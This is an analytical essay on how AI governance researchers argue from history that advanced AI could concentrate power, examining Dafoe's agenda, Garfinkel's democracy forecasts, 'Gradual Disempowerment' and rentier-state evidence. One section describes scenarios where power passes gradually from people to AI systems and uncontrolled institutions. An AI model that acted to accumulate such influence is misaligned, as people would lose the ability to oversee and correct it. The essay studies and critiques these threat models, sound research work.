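# How AI governance researchers use history to argue that AI will concentrate power

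## Dafoe's 2018 agenda and three ways of arguing from history

Power concentration is a shift of political, economic or military control towards fewer people or organisations. Several researchers in AI governance, the field that studies how laws, norms and institutions shape the building and use of artificial intelligence, think that advanced AI could cause such a shift, and they use history to support this view. Most of the argument appears in four bodies of work. The political scientist Allan Dafoe set out a research agenda for the field, mostly as questions, in *AI Governance* (2018). Ben Garfinkel, who later became head of the Centre for the Governance of AI that Dafoe founded, has written historical essays with forecasts spanning centuries. In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state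 as AI replaces them, with power passing to AI systems as well as to elites. Forethought, a research organisation, studies AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group of people uses AI to seize control.

### Counting cases, building theories, drawing analogies

There are three ways to argue from history to a claim about AI. One is to count how often an outcome occurred in a reference class, the set of past cases used to judge a new one. For example, few states in recorded history were democracies, so perhaps few future states will be. The result depends on which cases the writer includes and whether the conditions behind the old frequency still hold.

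A writer can also draw a causal theory from past cases. For example, one might argue that rulers shared power when they needed people's taxes and military service, so they would share less once AI supplied both. A few exceptions need not refute such a theory, but it fails if rulers shared power for some other reason, or if they would still need people's taxes and service even with AI.

An analogy with a single episode requires the least evidence. For example, Britain industrialized first and pulled ahead of its rivals, so the first country to build advanced AI might do the same. The weakness is that history contains so many episodes that a writer can usually find one to match a conclusion they already hold.

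Researchers also use history both to predict who will hold power and to find ways of governing a technology. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, is an example of the second use. Studying its failure helps explain why such agreements are hard to reach, but reveals very little about whether a new technology concentrates power. The two uses are easy to confuse because they often involve the same episodes.

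### Power in the 2018 agenda

Dafoe names four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The first is "robust totalitarianism", and the others are war between great powers, superhuman AI systems that do not share human values, and a gradual erosion of values under competition. Lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors could lead to totalitarianism by shifting control from the public to elites, "and especially leaders". Democracies could backslide or be captured.

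That statement describes only what could happen, and elsewhere in the agenda Dafoe leaves open whether AI will concentrate power. He lists, among the strategic properties that researchers should investigate, whether particular kinds of AI will be "centralizing/decentralizing of power", and whether they will favour authoritarianism or democracy. The wording leaves room for different systems to have different effects, and for their builders to have some choice over those effects.

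The agenda's fullest discussion of domestic politics lists six factors that seem especially important to whether a government is liberal and democratic: the distribution of wealth and economic assets, surveillance technology, repression technology, persuasion technology, personal adviser technology, and technology for collective action. Dafoe writes only two sentences on inequality and forms of government, essentially suggesting that someone review the existing literature. He discusses surveillance at greater length, arguing that searches, emails, location signals and face recognition may soon reveal a person's behaviour, intentions and social network without any special effort to collect this information. The first effect would be to strengthen whoever can use it, plausibly governments.

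The economic argument is more developed. Digital products cost a great deal to create and almost nothing to copy, so the best one can take most of a market. AI adds a feedback loop in which a better service attracts more customers, who supply data that improve the service. If such returns to scale persist, Dafoe expects an international AI oligopoly in which a few firms capture most of the value. Labour's share of income would also shrink as AI approached human ability, and inequality would rise because ownership of capital is far more unequal than the capacity to work. In a podcast interview from the same year, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world for the possibility that...* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), Dafoe added that governments might respond by retreating from free trade and building up national AI champions, as they once did with oil companies, car makers and aircraft manufacturers.

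Some technologies could also help citizens. Personal AI advisers could let them take part in politics with better information and less effort. Software could find scattered supporters of a neglected position and help them act together. For example, a voter in an American election might pledge to back a third-party candidate, provided that 40% of the other voters did too. Cryptography could reduce the conflict between security and privacy. Homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on data that stay encrypted, could let the police search records for evidence of a crime without reading them.

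How reassuring this is depends partly on timing. Dafoe guessed in 2018 that good personal advisers would need something close to artificial general intelligence, AI that can reason across many domains, and would therefore come late. A mass surveillance system might be much easier to build. If so, governments would have surveillance systems well before citizens had good advisers.

Dafoe treats concentrated power as a possible safeguard as well as a danger. He writes that several cooperating powers could keep AI safe, but that doing so "may require concentration of power and authority". He wants the institutions that keep AI safe to resist both totalitarian capture and the tyranny of the majority, and points to elections, independent courts, federalism and constitutional rights as protections. Whether those protections would hold under AI is close to the question that the other three bodies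 of work address.

### The history behind the agenda

The agenda is very concerned with power but contains little historical argument about it. Several of its historical examples illustrate something else. Penicillin received no serious funding until about ten years after Fleming discovered it, which shows how easily people miss an important technology. The Sputnik example does bear on power, because it shows that public opinion can move policy against the wishes of leaders. The Eisenhower administration did not want a space race, but within months the satellite had set off a reorientation of American technology policy.

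Dafoe presents the larger comparisons as questions. He suggests looking at the nuclear arms race, and at industrialization, electrification and computerization, then asks, "In what ways do each of these fail as analogies?" These passages concern the world economy and races between countries, so even a good answer would not show who gains power inside a state. He uses other episodes, such as the Baruch Plan and the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles, as lessons for governing AI.

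Dafoe gave part of the answer for nuclear weapons in his interview with Wiblin and Harris. He argued that the incentive to develop AI is far stronger because AI could benefit every sector of the economy, while nuclear energy was useful but never essential. Planners in the 1940s could also identify the steps in nuclear production that made sense only for a country considering a bomb, and concentrate controls there, but an AI agent built for a harmless task can often do a dangerous one. Dafoe was also wary of reading much into the failure of the Baruch Plan. He mostly blamed Stalin and the Soviet Union, which would make the episode a poor test of whether binding international control can work.

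Dafoe makes his main historical claim about domestic power in one sentence. He says that dictators have needed the consent of officers and soldiers to carry out repression, and that autonomous weapons could remove this need. He calls this consent "one check on leaders" but gives no cases. His causal claim needs evidence of how often soldiers have refused and what happened when they did.

Dafoe makes a somewhat larger argument in a later work, *AI Governance*, a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* that shares its title with the agenda. The chapter treats AI as a general purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through most of the economy and changes many industries, as steam and electricity did. Dafoe uses past examples as a reference class and finds that such technologies have tended to raise growth, shift wealth and power between groups, provoke resistance from people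 who expected to lose, and matter a great deal to military strength.

This is decent evidence that AI will redistribute power, but much weaker evidence about who will receive it. Information technologies, a partly overlapping class, have both centralized and decentralized power. The telegraph and radio let governments give orders to ambassadors and ship captains who had previously acted on their own judgement, while the printing press and modern encryption loosened central control. Dafoe declines to predict whether AI will strengthen the state, weaken it or turn it into something else.

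The chapter also gives a reason to doubt that the recent past is a guide. Over the past two centuries, technological change has on balance favoured labour and liberal institutions. Dafoe thinks this "arguably" happened because both complemented the new technologies, so economies and armies that used the technologies worked better when they also had labour and liberal institutions. If AI substitutes for people, the favourable trend could end. Here Dafoe is arguing from a theory of why past cases turned out as they did, rather than from a count of them.

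### Competition and technological determinism

Dafoe had set out the underlying theory in a 2015 paper on technological determinism, the view that technology largely fixes how society changes and leaves little to human choice. The position had a poor reputation. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, writers such as Langdon Winner, Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul described technology as an almost autonomous force. Social constructivists replied that a close look at the history of any invention reveals people arguing, making choices and running into dead ends, and that the bicycle, for example, could have looked different.

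Dafoe's version, military-economic adaptationism, doesn't assume that technology has a will of its own. When a new technology appears, most groups are free to ignore it until one group adopts it and gains an economic or military advantage. The others must then adopt it too, or lose resources and eventually territory or markets to that group. Over many rounds of competition, the technologies that confer an advantage spread, along with the institutions that go with them, whether or not people like the result. In *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable & how to shape AI development anyway* (2025), a podcast interview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe replied to an old saying that technology merely opens a door by arguing that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

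Dafoe supports the theory with large patterns, citing the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, the return of Germany and Japan to their pre-war economic paths within a decade of 1945, and the tendency of archaeologists to find simpler societies the deeper they dig. These patterns show that history has regularities, but not that competition produced them, and post-war recovery in particular has other plausible explanations. Agriculture fits the theory better, because its spread is hard to explain as the combined result of what people wanted. It spread across much of the world even though, as Dafoe told 80,000 Hours, the health and welfare of the median person probably declined for a long time afterwards.

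The theory holds only under certain conditions, the most important of which is scale. Competition can leave societies with few options over centuries, but individual decisions can still settle a great deal over a few years in one workshop or ministry. Dafoe can therefore hold both that 80,000 Hours listeners should expect strong structural pressures and that what happens at pivotal moments depends on the character and ideas of the people involved. The mechanism also implies that the pressure to adopt should be weaker where rivals are few or can make and enforce an agreement.

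Critics object that this kind of talk takes away people's sense that they can choose and gives firms an excuse to do what they already wanted to do. Kulveit and co-authors have faced similar complaints of determinism. Dafoe answers that people who want to change the course of history need to know where the system will resist change, so that they can put their effort where it will have a lasting effect. That seems right but incomplete. By 2025 Dafoe was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, one of the companies in the race, and a claim that competition leaves no choice deserves more scrutiny when a competitor's employee makes it.

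A more important gap for predicting power concentration is that the theory doesn't determine which institutions work best. Competition might favour a broad democracy with educated workers or a small elite with capable machines. The reasoning can also become circular if a researcher calls an institution "adaptive" because it survived, then explains its survival by its adaptiveness. To predict that AI will concentrate power, a researcher needs independent evidence that states or firms run by fewer people would outcompete the rest.

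### What follows from the choice of analogy

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, shows the problem with single analogies unusually clearly. It compares generative AI with four technologies, which Vermeer chose mainly because influential people were already recommending parts of their governance for AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI had proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The signatories of a statement published by Mozilla wanted the openness associated with the early Internet. Others had called for a pause on some research, like geneticists' pause on certain DNA experiments in the 1970s.

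The four technologies differ in the features Vermeer considers most relevant to governing them. "Dual use" here means having both civilian and military applications.

| Technology | Security or safety risks | Dual use | High barriers to development | Physical assets to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Internet | No | Yes | Decreasing over time | Yes |
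| Encryption products | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Vermeer then describes three possible futures for AI. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can track, nuclear governance is a useful model. If the risks are minimal, governments could leave most of the work to private bodies, as they did with the Internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, genetic engineering may be a better model. Encryption is a warning for this third case, because American export controls failed to keep it from determined users abroad and probably cost American software firms business. Since each model suits a different set of facts about AI, anyone who starts by choosing a model is assuming the facts that would justify it.

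Vermeer uses these cases to discuss how to govern AI, but they also support conflicting conclusions about who would gain power from it. Only ten countries have ever built or acquired nuclear weapons, though President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. But the American monopoly, which some policymakers expected to keep, ended with the Soviet test of 1949. The US government paid for much of the Internet's early development and then handed control to private organisations, one of which later refused its request to change technical standards to help lawful surveillance. Service providers have since consolidated, leading some people to argue that the network is no longer competitive. Encryption began as a government preserve and is now built into ordinary web browsers.

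A researcher who argues from one of these cases has to show that AI shares the feature that caused the outcome. For nuclear weapons, the likely causes are scarce fissile material and enormous cost. For encryption, the cause was that anyone could copy the knowledge.

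## The argument from the rarity of democracy and the effects of industrialization

Nearly all states were dictatorships for most of the five thousand years since states first appeared. Democracy has been common for only about two hundred years. In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) used this contrast to argue that democracy will probably recede over the next several centuries. His blog post makes two independent arguments. The first is that democracy has historically been rare, and trends this recent often reverse. The second is a causal theory that industrialization gave elites reasons to accept democracy and that full automation would remove those reasons.

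Garfinkel counts a country as a "proper democracy" only if elections at least indirectly choose its most important leaders, a large share of the population can vote, and officials count the votes more or less accurately and equally.

### Counting states and counting trends

Historians know little about Uruk, the first state, but the most common theory is that a small class of priests ruled it. Monarchy came somewhat later, spread across the Near East and lasted for thousands of years. A few small Greek states came close to proper democracy for a couple of centuries. But states with democratic features tended to lose them as they grew or fell under the influence of larger neighbours.

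Given how rare democracy has been, two centuries of democratic progress are weak evidence that it will last. Other trends, such as Greek democracy and European witch-hunting, lasted about as long and then ended. Witch-hunting took off early in the sixteenth century, killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people, and had practically vanished by the early eighteenth. Garfinkel also lists trends that have not reversed, including the spread of Christianity and Islam and the rise of the state.

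He first put the chance of a decline at four in five, then cut it to 65% after reflection and some comments from readers, calling the new figure "mostly made-up". He expects that in a thousand years, if at least a million people still exist and largely govern themselves, a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies than today. Today's share is between 10% and 50%, depending on how strictly one defines democracy. He was more hopeful about the coming decades, telling one reader that he saw about a 70% chance that the average country would be more democratic in 2050 than in 2021. This was partly because he thought the harm from automation would take a while to arrive unless AI progressed very fast.

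Garfinkel bases his number mainly on the rarity of democracy. If the rise of democracy is mostly cultural, he expects it to recede at some point in a thousand years, as cultural waves tend to. If economic conditions caused it, he thinks future changes are at best about as likely to help democracy as to harm it. If the two explanations were equally likely, a cultural wave had an 80% chance of receding, and economic changes had a 50% chance of harming democracy, the overall chance of decline would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. Garfinkel gives no such breakdown, but the example shows how much depends on the 80%, which would have to come from a count of past trends.

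One reader pointed out that Garfinkel's post mixes two reference classes, past states and trends that had already lasted a couple of centuries. Very few past states were proper democracies, but nobody has counted how many of those trends went on to last much longer. Garfinkel wrote that such trends "often" reverse, but a handful of examples is consistent with a true rate of either 5% or 80%. The reader suggested staying closer to even odds until someone had checked. Garfinkel agreed that a rough database would be valuable and proposed starting with well-documented periods. The late Roman Empire, for example, includes both the rise of Christianity, which lasted, and the worship of the sun god Sol Invictus, which was much less durable. He also warned that historians may record fewer of the short-lived trends, which would make trends look more durable than they are, even in a careful count.

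Counting only states is also a choice, and another reader asked why the count should begin with them. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that people lived in fairly equal bands without rulers until about twelve thousand years ago, which would make autocracy the exception. Other researchers dispute this and think early foragers often lived in unequal, stratified groups. One could also count only industrialized states, where democracy is common. Each choice gives different odds, and justifying one requires a theory of why foragers, farmers and factory workers lived under different kinds of government.

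### What automation would undo

Garfinkel takes his theory from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who study how economies shape political institutions. They argue that elites resist democracy because it forces them to live with policies that ordinary people prefer. This resistance weakens when elites fear those policies less or fear revolt more. Extending the vote appeases a crowd more credibly than promises alone, because elites can easily break promises after a crisis, and a wider vote reduces their power to do so.

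Industrialization gave the rich less reason to fear redistribution. In an agrarian economy the rich own land, and a government can seize an estate and divide it among the farmers without losing much output. Dividing up a car factory would reduce output far more, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Incomes also tend to be less unequal in industrial societies, so voters have less reason to demand drastic redistribution. Owners who need educated workers also benefit from the taxes that pay for schools.

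Garfinkel expects much of this to reverse if machines do all the work. People would live on welfare payments or investment returns, and a huge number might have only the welfare payments. The gap between rich and poor would widen, and would obviously have nothing to do with merit. Redistribution would also disrupt production less, which might make voters more willing to demand it. Schools would no longer raise output, so elites would lose their economic reason to pay for them.

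Industrialization had also made revolt more threatening to elites. It brought people together in cities, where they could form large crowds. The mass armies that came with it armed ordinary men, who could resist conscription until they won concessions. Long supply chains meant that unrest in one place could stop production in many others. Automation would weaken each of these threats. Machines could put down crowds, a state with automated weapons would not need conscripts, and a strike by people whose work nobody needs would not harm elites.

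The argument depends on nearly complete automation. As long as some tasks still need people, automating the rest can raise demand for those tasks, which helps explain why wages rose through two centuries of mechanization. Garfinkel gives the example of an economy where people live on cheese sandwiches. Automating cheese production raises the demand for workers in bread factories, but automating bread production as well leaves almost no jobs.

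Garfinkel also mentions ways in which automation could help democracy. If the economy grew enormously, elites might be more willing to share the wealth. Automated vote-counting and law enforcement might protect democratic institutions from tampering, although the same tools could protect a dictatorship. The theory also leaves much of the past unexplained, such as why India has long been a democracy and China has not. One reader objected that automation might lead to rule by a fairly large class of people who own the machines, rather than by a dictator. The theory gives a reason to think that most people will lose power, but it doesn't indicate how concentrated power will become.

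### Mass armies and voting rights

The military part of the theory is the easiest to check, because mass armies have already risen and declined. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, compared thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, soldiers mostly had to get their food from the land around them, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Railways let states supply such armies and mobilize up to 10% of their populations. In the late twentieth century, precise long-range weapons made large armies less useful.

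Onorato and colleagues tested whether armies changed in size after three dates: 1789, the year of the French Revolution; 1859, when an army first made major use of railways in war; and 1970, a threshold in the development of cruise missiles. Armies grew after 1859 and shrank after 1970, but did not change significantly after 1789. When the researchers added the length of each country's railways and whether it had cruise missiles to the analysis, the effects of the two later dates became smaller and statistically insignificant. The railway result is more secure because governments seldom laid extra track in expectation of a war, while the researchers have no similar assurance about missiles.

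This is good evidence that one technology can make ordinary people militarily necessary and that another can make them less so. It is weaker evidence about voting. Onorato and colleagues set out to explain the size of armies, and they note that a state can mobilize everyone without being democratic, as long as those who fight have the same rights as everyone else, however limited those rights are. In the 1940s, for example, the Chinese People's Liberation Army fought after land reform had abolished landlords' privileges.

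The timing also fits the theory poorly. Great powers have fielded smaller armies since about 1970, but von Knebel (2026) notes in *Tearing at the Seams?* that more people live in democracies today than ever before. Perhaps workers and taxpayers had enough leverage to keep democracy going even as soldiers lost theirs. If so, a democracy can survive the loss of one support, and the danger is losing most of them together.

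### Whether high incomes protect democracy

In *Democratic capitalism at the crossroads*, the political scientist Carles Boix argues instead that industrialization had opposite effects on democracy at different times. In the Manchester of the first industrial revolution, firms hired unskilled workers at low wages, inequality rose, and at most the well-off could vote. Later, the firms running Detroit's assembly lines needed semi-skilled and skilled workers, whose higher wages reduced inequality and made universal suffrage possible. On this account, the prospects for democracy depend heavily on what kind of worker the owners of capital need. Full automation would then be worse for democracy than Manchester's industrialization, since owners would need no workers.

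Boix nevertheless doubts that automation must endanger democracy, mainly because incomes are now ten to fifteen times higher than when industrialization began. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021), he counts 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007. Half occurred in countries with an income per head below $2,500, another third in countries between $2,500 and $5,000, and none in countries above $10,000. In a talk that Dafoe hosted (GovAI, *Carles Boix and Sir Tim Besley on Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads*), Boix put the yearly risk of breakdown at about 6% for poor democracies, a rate at which half would fail within about eleven years, and at practically zero for very rich ones.

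Boix suggests that wealth makes democracy more likely because an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many, so the rich in a rich country will put up with higher taxes. This works only if the value of an extra dollar falls by more than half each time income doubles. If it falls by exactly half, losing 30% of one's income hurts as much at $300,000 as at $30,000, and growth doesn't make a given tax rate easier to bear.

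Elections are Boix's other reason for hope. Politicians who fear losing office have an incentive to help people harmed by automation, and a rich country can afford to do so. He adds that this works only if the shock is not too abrupt and politicians still answer to voters. He worries about the second condition. The richest 0.01% of American households supplied 10–15% of campaign contributions in federal elections until the early 1990s, and 40% in 2012.

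Rich democracies have an impressive record, but all of them needed their people's work, so we can't use their record to separate the effect of wealth from the effect of needing workers. Boix cites research covering every sovereign country since 1900, which found that high development cancels the harm inequality does to democracy, but those economies all ran on human labour. He also considered full automation less likely than partial automation in which highly skilled people keep their jobs, relying on 2017 estimates that rated such jobs as hard to automate. Those estimates predate AI systems that write software and prove theorems.

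Researchers also disagree about how well democracies recover once they start to decline. According to *Why Democracies Survive* (2022), democracies that backslid have survived more often than not, partly because of economic conditions. But von Knebel cites a study that found that only a fifth of democracies avoided breakdown once they had begun to turn autocratic, and that economic development did not protect them at that stage. The two works probably use different thresholds for when a decline begins.

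Boix is more pessimistic about poorer countries. Companies that no longer need cheap labour may move their factories back to rich countries, leaving industrializing states with less growth, a smaller middle class and little money to reduce the harm. Garfinkel's forecast is measured in people rather than states, so it could come true if democracy declined in a few populous middle-income countries, even if every rich democracy survived.

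Researchers also disagree about whether AI wealth will resemble factories or land. Boix expects digital know-how to move easily across borders, so voters could not tax it as heavily and its owners would have less reason to fear them. Von Knebel worries that data and computing power may be more like oil, which cannot be moved abroad to avoid taxes and has helped autocracies survive. Both could be partly right, since a company can copy its software abroad in minutes but cannot easily move its data centres.

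### Why democracies have lasted

Drawing on a literature review, von Knebel restates Garfinkel's causal argument and separately asks why democracies have lasted once they existed. That second question is relevant to Dafoe's theory of military and economic competition because the theory doesn't determine which institutions win.

Von Knebel identifies three advantages that democracies have had. Acemoglu, Robinson and two co-authors found that income per head rises by about 20% after a country democratizes, though the evidence on whether democracies innovate more is mixed. Democracies have also won a large share of their wars, perhaps because leaders who must face voters and open criticism choose their wars more carefully. They have also handled information better than regimes such as the Soviet Union, whose planners could not process enough to run the economy centrally.

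AI could erode all three of these democratic advantages. If AI systems do the research, free societies have no obvious lead in innovation. Automated weapons would make the loyalty of soldiers less valuable. A central government could use AI to process the information that overwhelmed Soviet planners, and von Knebel considers democracies' advantage in handling information the most likely to vanish. These are mostly reasons to expect democracies to lose an edge, not reasons to expect autocracies to gain one. Competition would start to favour dictatorship only if autocrats benefited more from AI than democracies did, for example by pooling everyone's data or by deploying weapons that democracies hesitate to use. Von Knebel suggests both possibilities, but they remain conjectures.

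Unlike Garfinkel, von Knebel also doubts that fear of revolt was the main force behind modern democracy. Countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per hundred people in 2007 and still needed NATO air power to remove Muammar Gaddafi. But gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat from strikes and crowds, and von Knebel also notes that the British prime minister Earl Grey reportedly wanted electoral reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". If fear of revolt mattered little, automated policing is a smaller danger than Garfinkel thinks, and most of the risk comes from elites no longer needing soldiers and workers.

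Von Knebel considers two routes to autocracy most plausible. On the economic route, automation widens inequality, which makes redistribution costlier for elites, who then fight harder to block it and so widen inequality further. On the military route, rulers stop needing soldiers just as suppressing opponents takes fewer resources. Boix explains that dictators rarely know who sincerely supports them, and that the better information surveillance provides lets them pick out individual opponents instead of provoking a whole population. Von Knebel concedes that modern democracy is so young that samples are small and causes are hard to separate.

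### Farming, industry and the pace of change

How soon any of this could happen depends partly on whether AI resembles electricity or a rarer kind of technology. Garfinkel (2023) considers both possibilities in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, a chapter in the same Oxford handbook as Dafoe's. He argues that AI is beginning to emerge as a general purpose technology. Earlier ones, such as electricity and the digital computer, typically brought the kind of broad changes Dafoe describes. But those changes came very gradually, and at different times in different places, because many obstacles slowed the technologies' use. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, likewise expects AI's full economic impact to take time and to depend on policy choices.

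For AI that replaced human labour in most domains, however, Garfinkel finds only two close precedents, the Industrial Revolution and the Neolithic Revolution, in which people took up farming. The chapter's central claims are about how large and how fast the changes would be. They include political transformation, but they don't cover whether power would pass to fewer people.

In his 2021 post, Garfinkel describes farming as a change for the worse. He says foragers were fairly equal, often decided by consensus and rarely held slaves, while settled farming led to states, hierarchy and slavery. Industrialization eventually led towards democracy, though only after Boix's Manchester period. Both precedents are evidence that a change in how people produce things can transform politics, but their political effects were opposite, so a forecast of who gains has to rest on the causal theory.

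That theory also depends on how fast AI spreads. If AI spread as slowly as electricity did, voters could respond while elites still needed many of them. In 2021 Garfinkel cited a survey in which the average AI researcher expected full automation within about 150 years. Von Knebel considers large-scale automation particularly likely within five to ten years. On Von Knebel's timeline, voters would have only a few elections to act while employers and governments still depended on them.

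## The argument that states serve the people they depend on

Garfinkel's causal theory explains why elites came to accept elections. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the economy and culture as well as the state. It relies on the dependence argument, the claim that rulers and elites shared power because they needed people's work, taxes and military service, and would share less if AI supplied these.

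Kulveit and colleagues observe that governments, markets and cultures mostly give people what they want, though with terrible exceptions. One reason is that people steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is that the institutions cannot run without people. For example, shoppers in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and the shoppers have money mainly because they do useful work too. Nobody has to plan this or care about coffee drinkers. Kulveit and colleagues think this unplanned influence may matter more than the deliberate kind.

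The next premise is that AI could remove the need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, but AI might replace human thought in almost every job. Firms and governments that insisted on human workers and human oversight would fall behind those that didn't, much as in Dafoe's theory of competition.

Institutions that no longer needed people would then serve them less well. Strikes would lose their force, as Garfinkel also argues, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would lose little revenue by neglecting its citizens' education. Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would only shift the problem, because citizens who live on state payments no longer fund the state. They would lose their economic leverage over the state and become dependent on it for their income, which would give it leverage over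 them.

### Whether people would lose power altogether

Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI might enrich an elite, but also fear that power will pass to AI systems and to institutions that nobody really controls. This could happen without a plot, even if every AI system follows its instructions. A company could hand its investment decisions to AI because AI makes better ones. Politicians could ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and eventually what the existing law is. In the milder scenario, people live comfortably but steadily lose influence. In the harsher one, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities while the economy booms.

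In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter expected power to concentrate in some people rather than leave human hands. The commenter argued that if AI systems faithfully served their owners, AI-run companies would pay their profits to shareholders, who would want to keep their power and could ask AI how to do so. The commenter couldn't think of a plausible story in which shareholders, dictators and corrupt politicians all lost out.

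One author conceded that the paper hadn't directly addressed this objection, but replied that even people with excellent advice might find it too hard to coordinate to stop a race that harms them all. Another reply was that chief executives and prime ministers already serve their institutions more than they direct them.

Kulveit and colleagues also cite an example from Millidge. English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position, so owning a lot of capital now may not protect anyone's position later. But the entrepreneurs were also people, so the example is evidence that a new human elite can displace an old one. History has no example of power passing to something other than people.

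### The cases and their roles

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people because they need them. In the United States, workers' share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, which they attribute to an economy that still consists mainly of people producing things for other people. They cite Charles Tilly's 1990 book on European states for the claim that states became more inclusive and responsive because they relied on citizens for labour, taxes and military service. For example, states that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to provide public schooling and extend political rights. They say that even the dictatorships in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped produce democracy two generations later.

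Their tobacco example is instead meant to show that power in one part of society can do damage in another. The industry spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes. But tobacco companies harmed people even though they needed human workers and customers throughout. In many countries they also eventually lost much of the fight, as governments taxed cigarettes and restricted advertising, and smoking declined.

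Kulveit and colleagues use the Indigenous cultures of North America to illustrate what disempowerment might look like. They describe these cultures as in some ways more vibrant than ever, with new tools for making art and stronger connections between tribes, yet marginal within modern states. They don't claim that a loss of dependence caused this outcome. The example might have supported such a claim, since settlers often wanted Indigenous people's land more than their labour, though disease and conquest would also be part of any explanation.

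The most important case is the rentier state, which lives mainly on outside income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on its citizens. It is the closest example we have of a state that needs its people less. Most of the other cases involve states that needed their people and served them, so they don't show what happens when that need shrinks. Political economists still use rentier state theory. *Statehood Without Capacity* (2026), a paper on weak states, repeats the view that rulers who depend on domestic taxes must bargain harder with society than rulers who live on rents.

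The analogy has also spread through writing on AI policy. The paper *Position* (2026) uses it to argue that governments should tax AI tokens before losing the incentive to look after citizens. It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about at least the last two. Gulf monarchies have generally given their citizens generous services and little political power. If states funded by AI followed that model, people might lose political power but remain fairly well off.

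### Schools and obedience

Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan for their claim about schooling, but her research supports it only partially. Most states built their primary school systems before they became democracies. Absolutist Prussia led Europe, while England lagged behind even though it industrialized first. Paglayan argues that elites wanted schools to teach obedience, and became especially willing to pay for them after ordinary people rebelled.

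Paglayan's data cover 40 European and Latin American countries between 1828 and 2015. Civil wars raised primary school enrolment by about 11 percentage points in the long run, from a prewar level of about 20%. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the government concentrated its schooling efforts on the provinces that had rebelled. Econlib's *Obedience School*, a review of Paglayan's book, quotes a passage about royal advisers in Prussia who proposed a separate rural curriculum that would be worthless for getting a city job.

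Rulers in this account did depend on their people not to revolt, but they tried to make them compliant rather than serve them. If schools began as a tool of control, a government with AI surveillance might decide it no longer needed schools. That would still be a loss, but the history doesn't support the paper's more flattering explanation of why states educated people.

In the United States, by contrast, wider political rights came before mass schooling. Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools* points out that almost all white men could vote by the time the movement for public schools took off in the 1830s.

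East Asia fits the dependence argument better, because governments there expanded primary education in the 1950s to support industrialization. But the Soviet Union had done the same in the 1930s and remained a dictatorship for another half-century. A need for educated workers might make democracy more likely, but it doesn't guarantee it.

### Oil and dictatorship

Political scientists disagree about whether oil keeps dictators in power. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) objected that countries with and without oil differ in many other ways, which could explain the pattern found in earlier studies. They instead used data going back to 1800 to track whether individual countries became less democratic as their resource income rose. Of the 53 resource-reliant countries they examined, 8 did, 19 showed the reverse, and the results for 26 were inconclusive.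 They concluded that there was no resource curse.

Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They argued that following only oil states is like running a drug trial without a control group. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but states without oil democratised further and faster.

They also argued that the effect of oil had changed. No country produced an economically significant amount before 1918, and foreign companies took most of the profits from non-Western oil until the late 1960s. Governments then nationalized the industry or negotiated better contracts. By one estimate, expropriation raised their share of the profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so at more than twice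 the rate of countries with it.

This timing is fairly good evidence for the dependence argument, because oil seems to have mattered only once governments controlled the money. Andersen and Ross admit that they can't prove nationalization was the cause. Oil money can also help rulers by letting them tax less or buy more support, and only the first means they need citizens less. The estimated effect isn't huge either. About $2,600 more oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by about one point out of 100 over five years if the change began in 1980, or nearly five points if it began in 1984.

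The history of oil also suggests that it matters who would collect the income from AI. If private companies kept most of it, the better comparison might be the period before the 1970s, when oil had no clear effect on democratization. The companies could still have a great deal of political influence, but that would be a different problem from the one rentier states illustrate.

Later research supports a narrower claim about existing dictatorships. Ross's (2015) literature review found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson) finds no consensus that a general curse exists, but substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilizes authoritarian rule. Institutions that predate the oil seem to matter too. Bergougui and Murshed (2020), using data on 100 developing countries from 1935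 to 2014, found initial evidence of a curse when they did not control for existing institutions that promote democracy. In a more recent test, *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll) found that Guyana's enormous oil discovery had not transformed its politics in the way the theory suggests.

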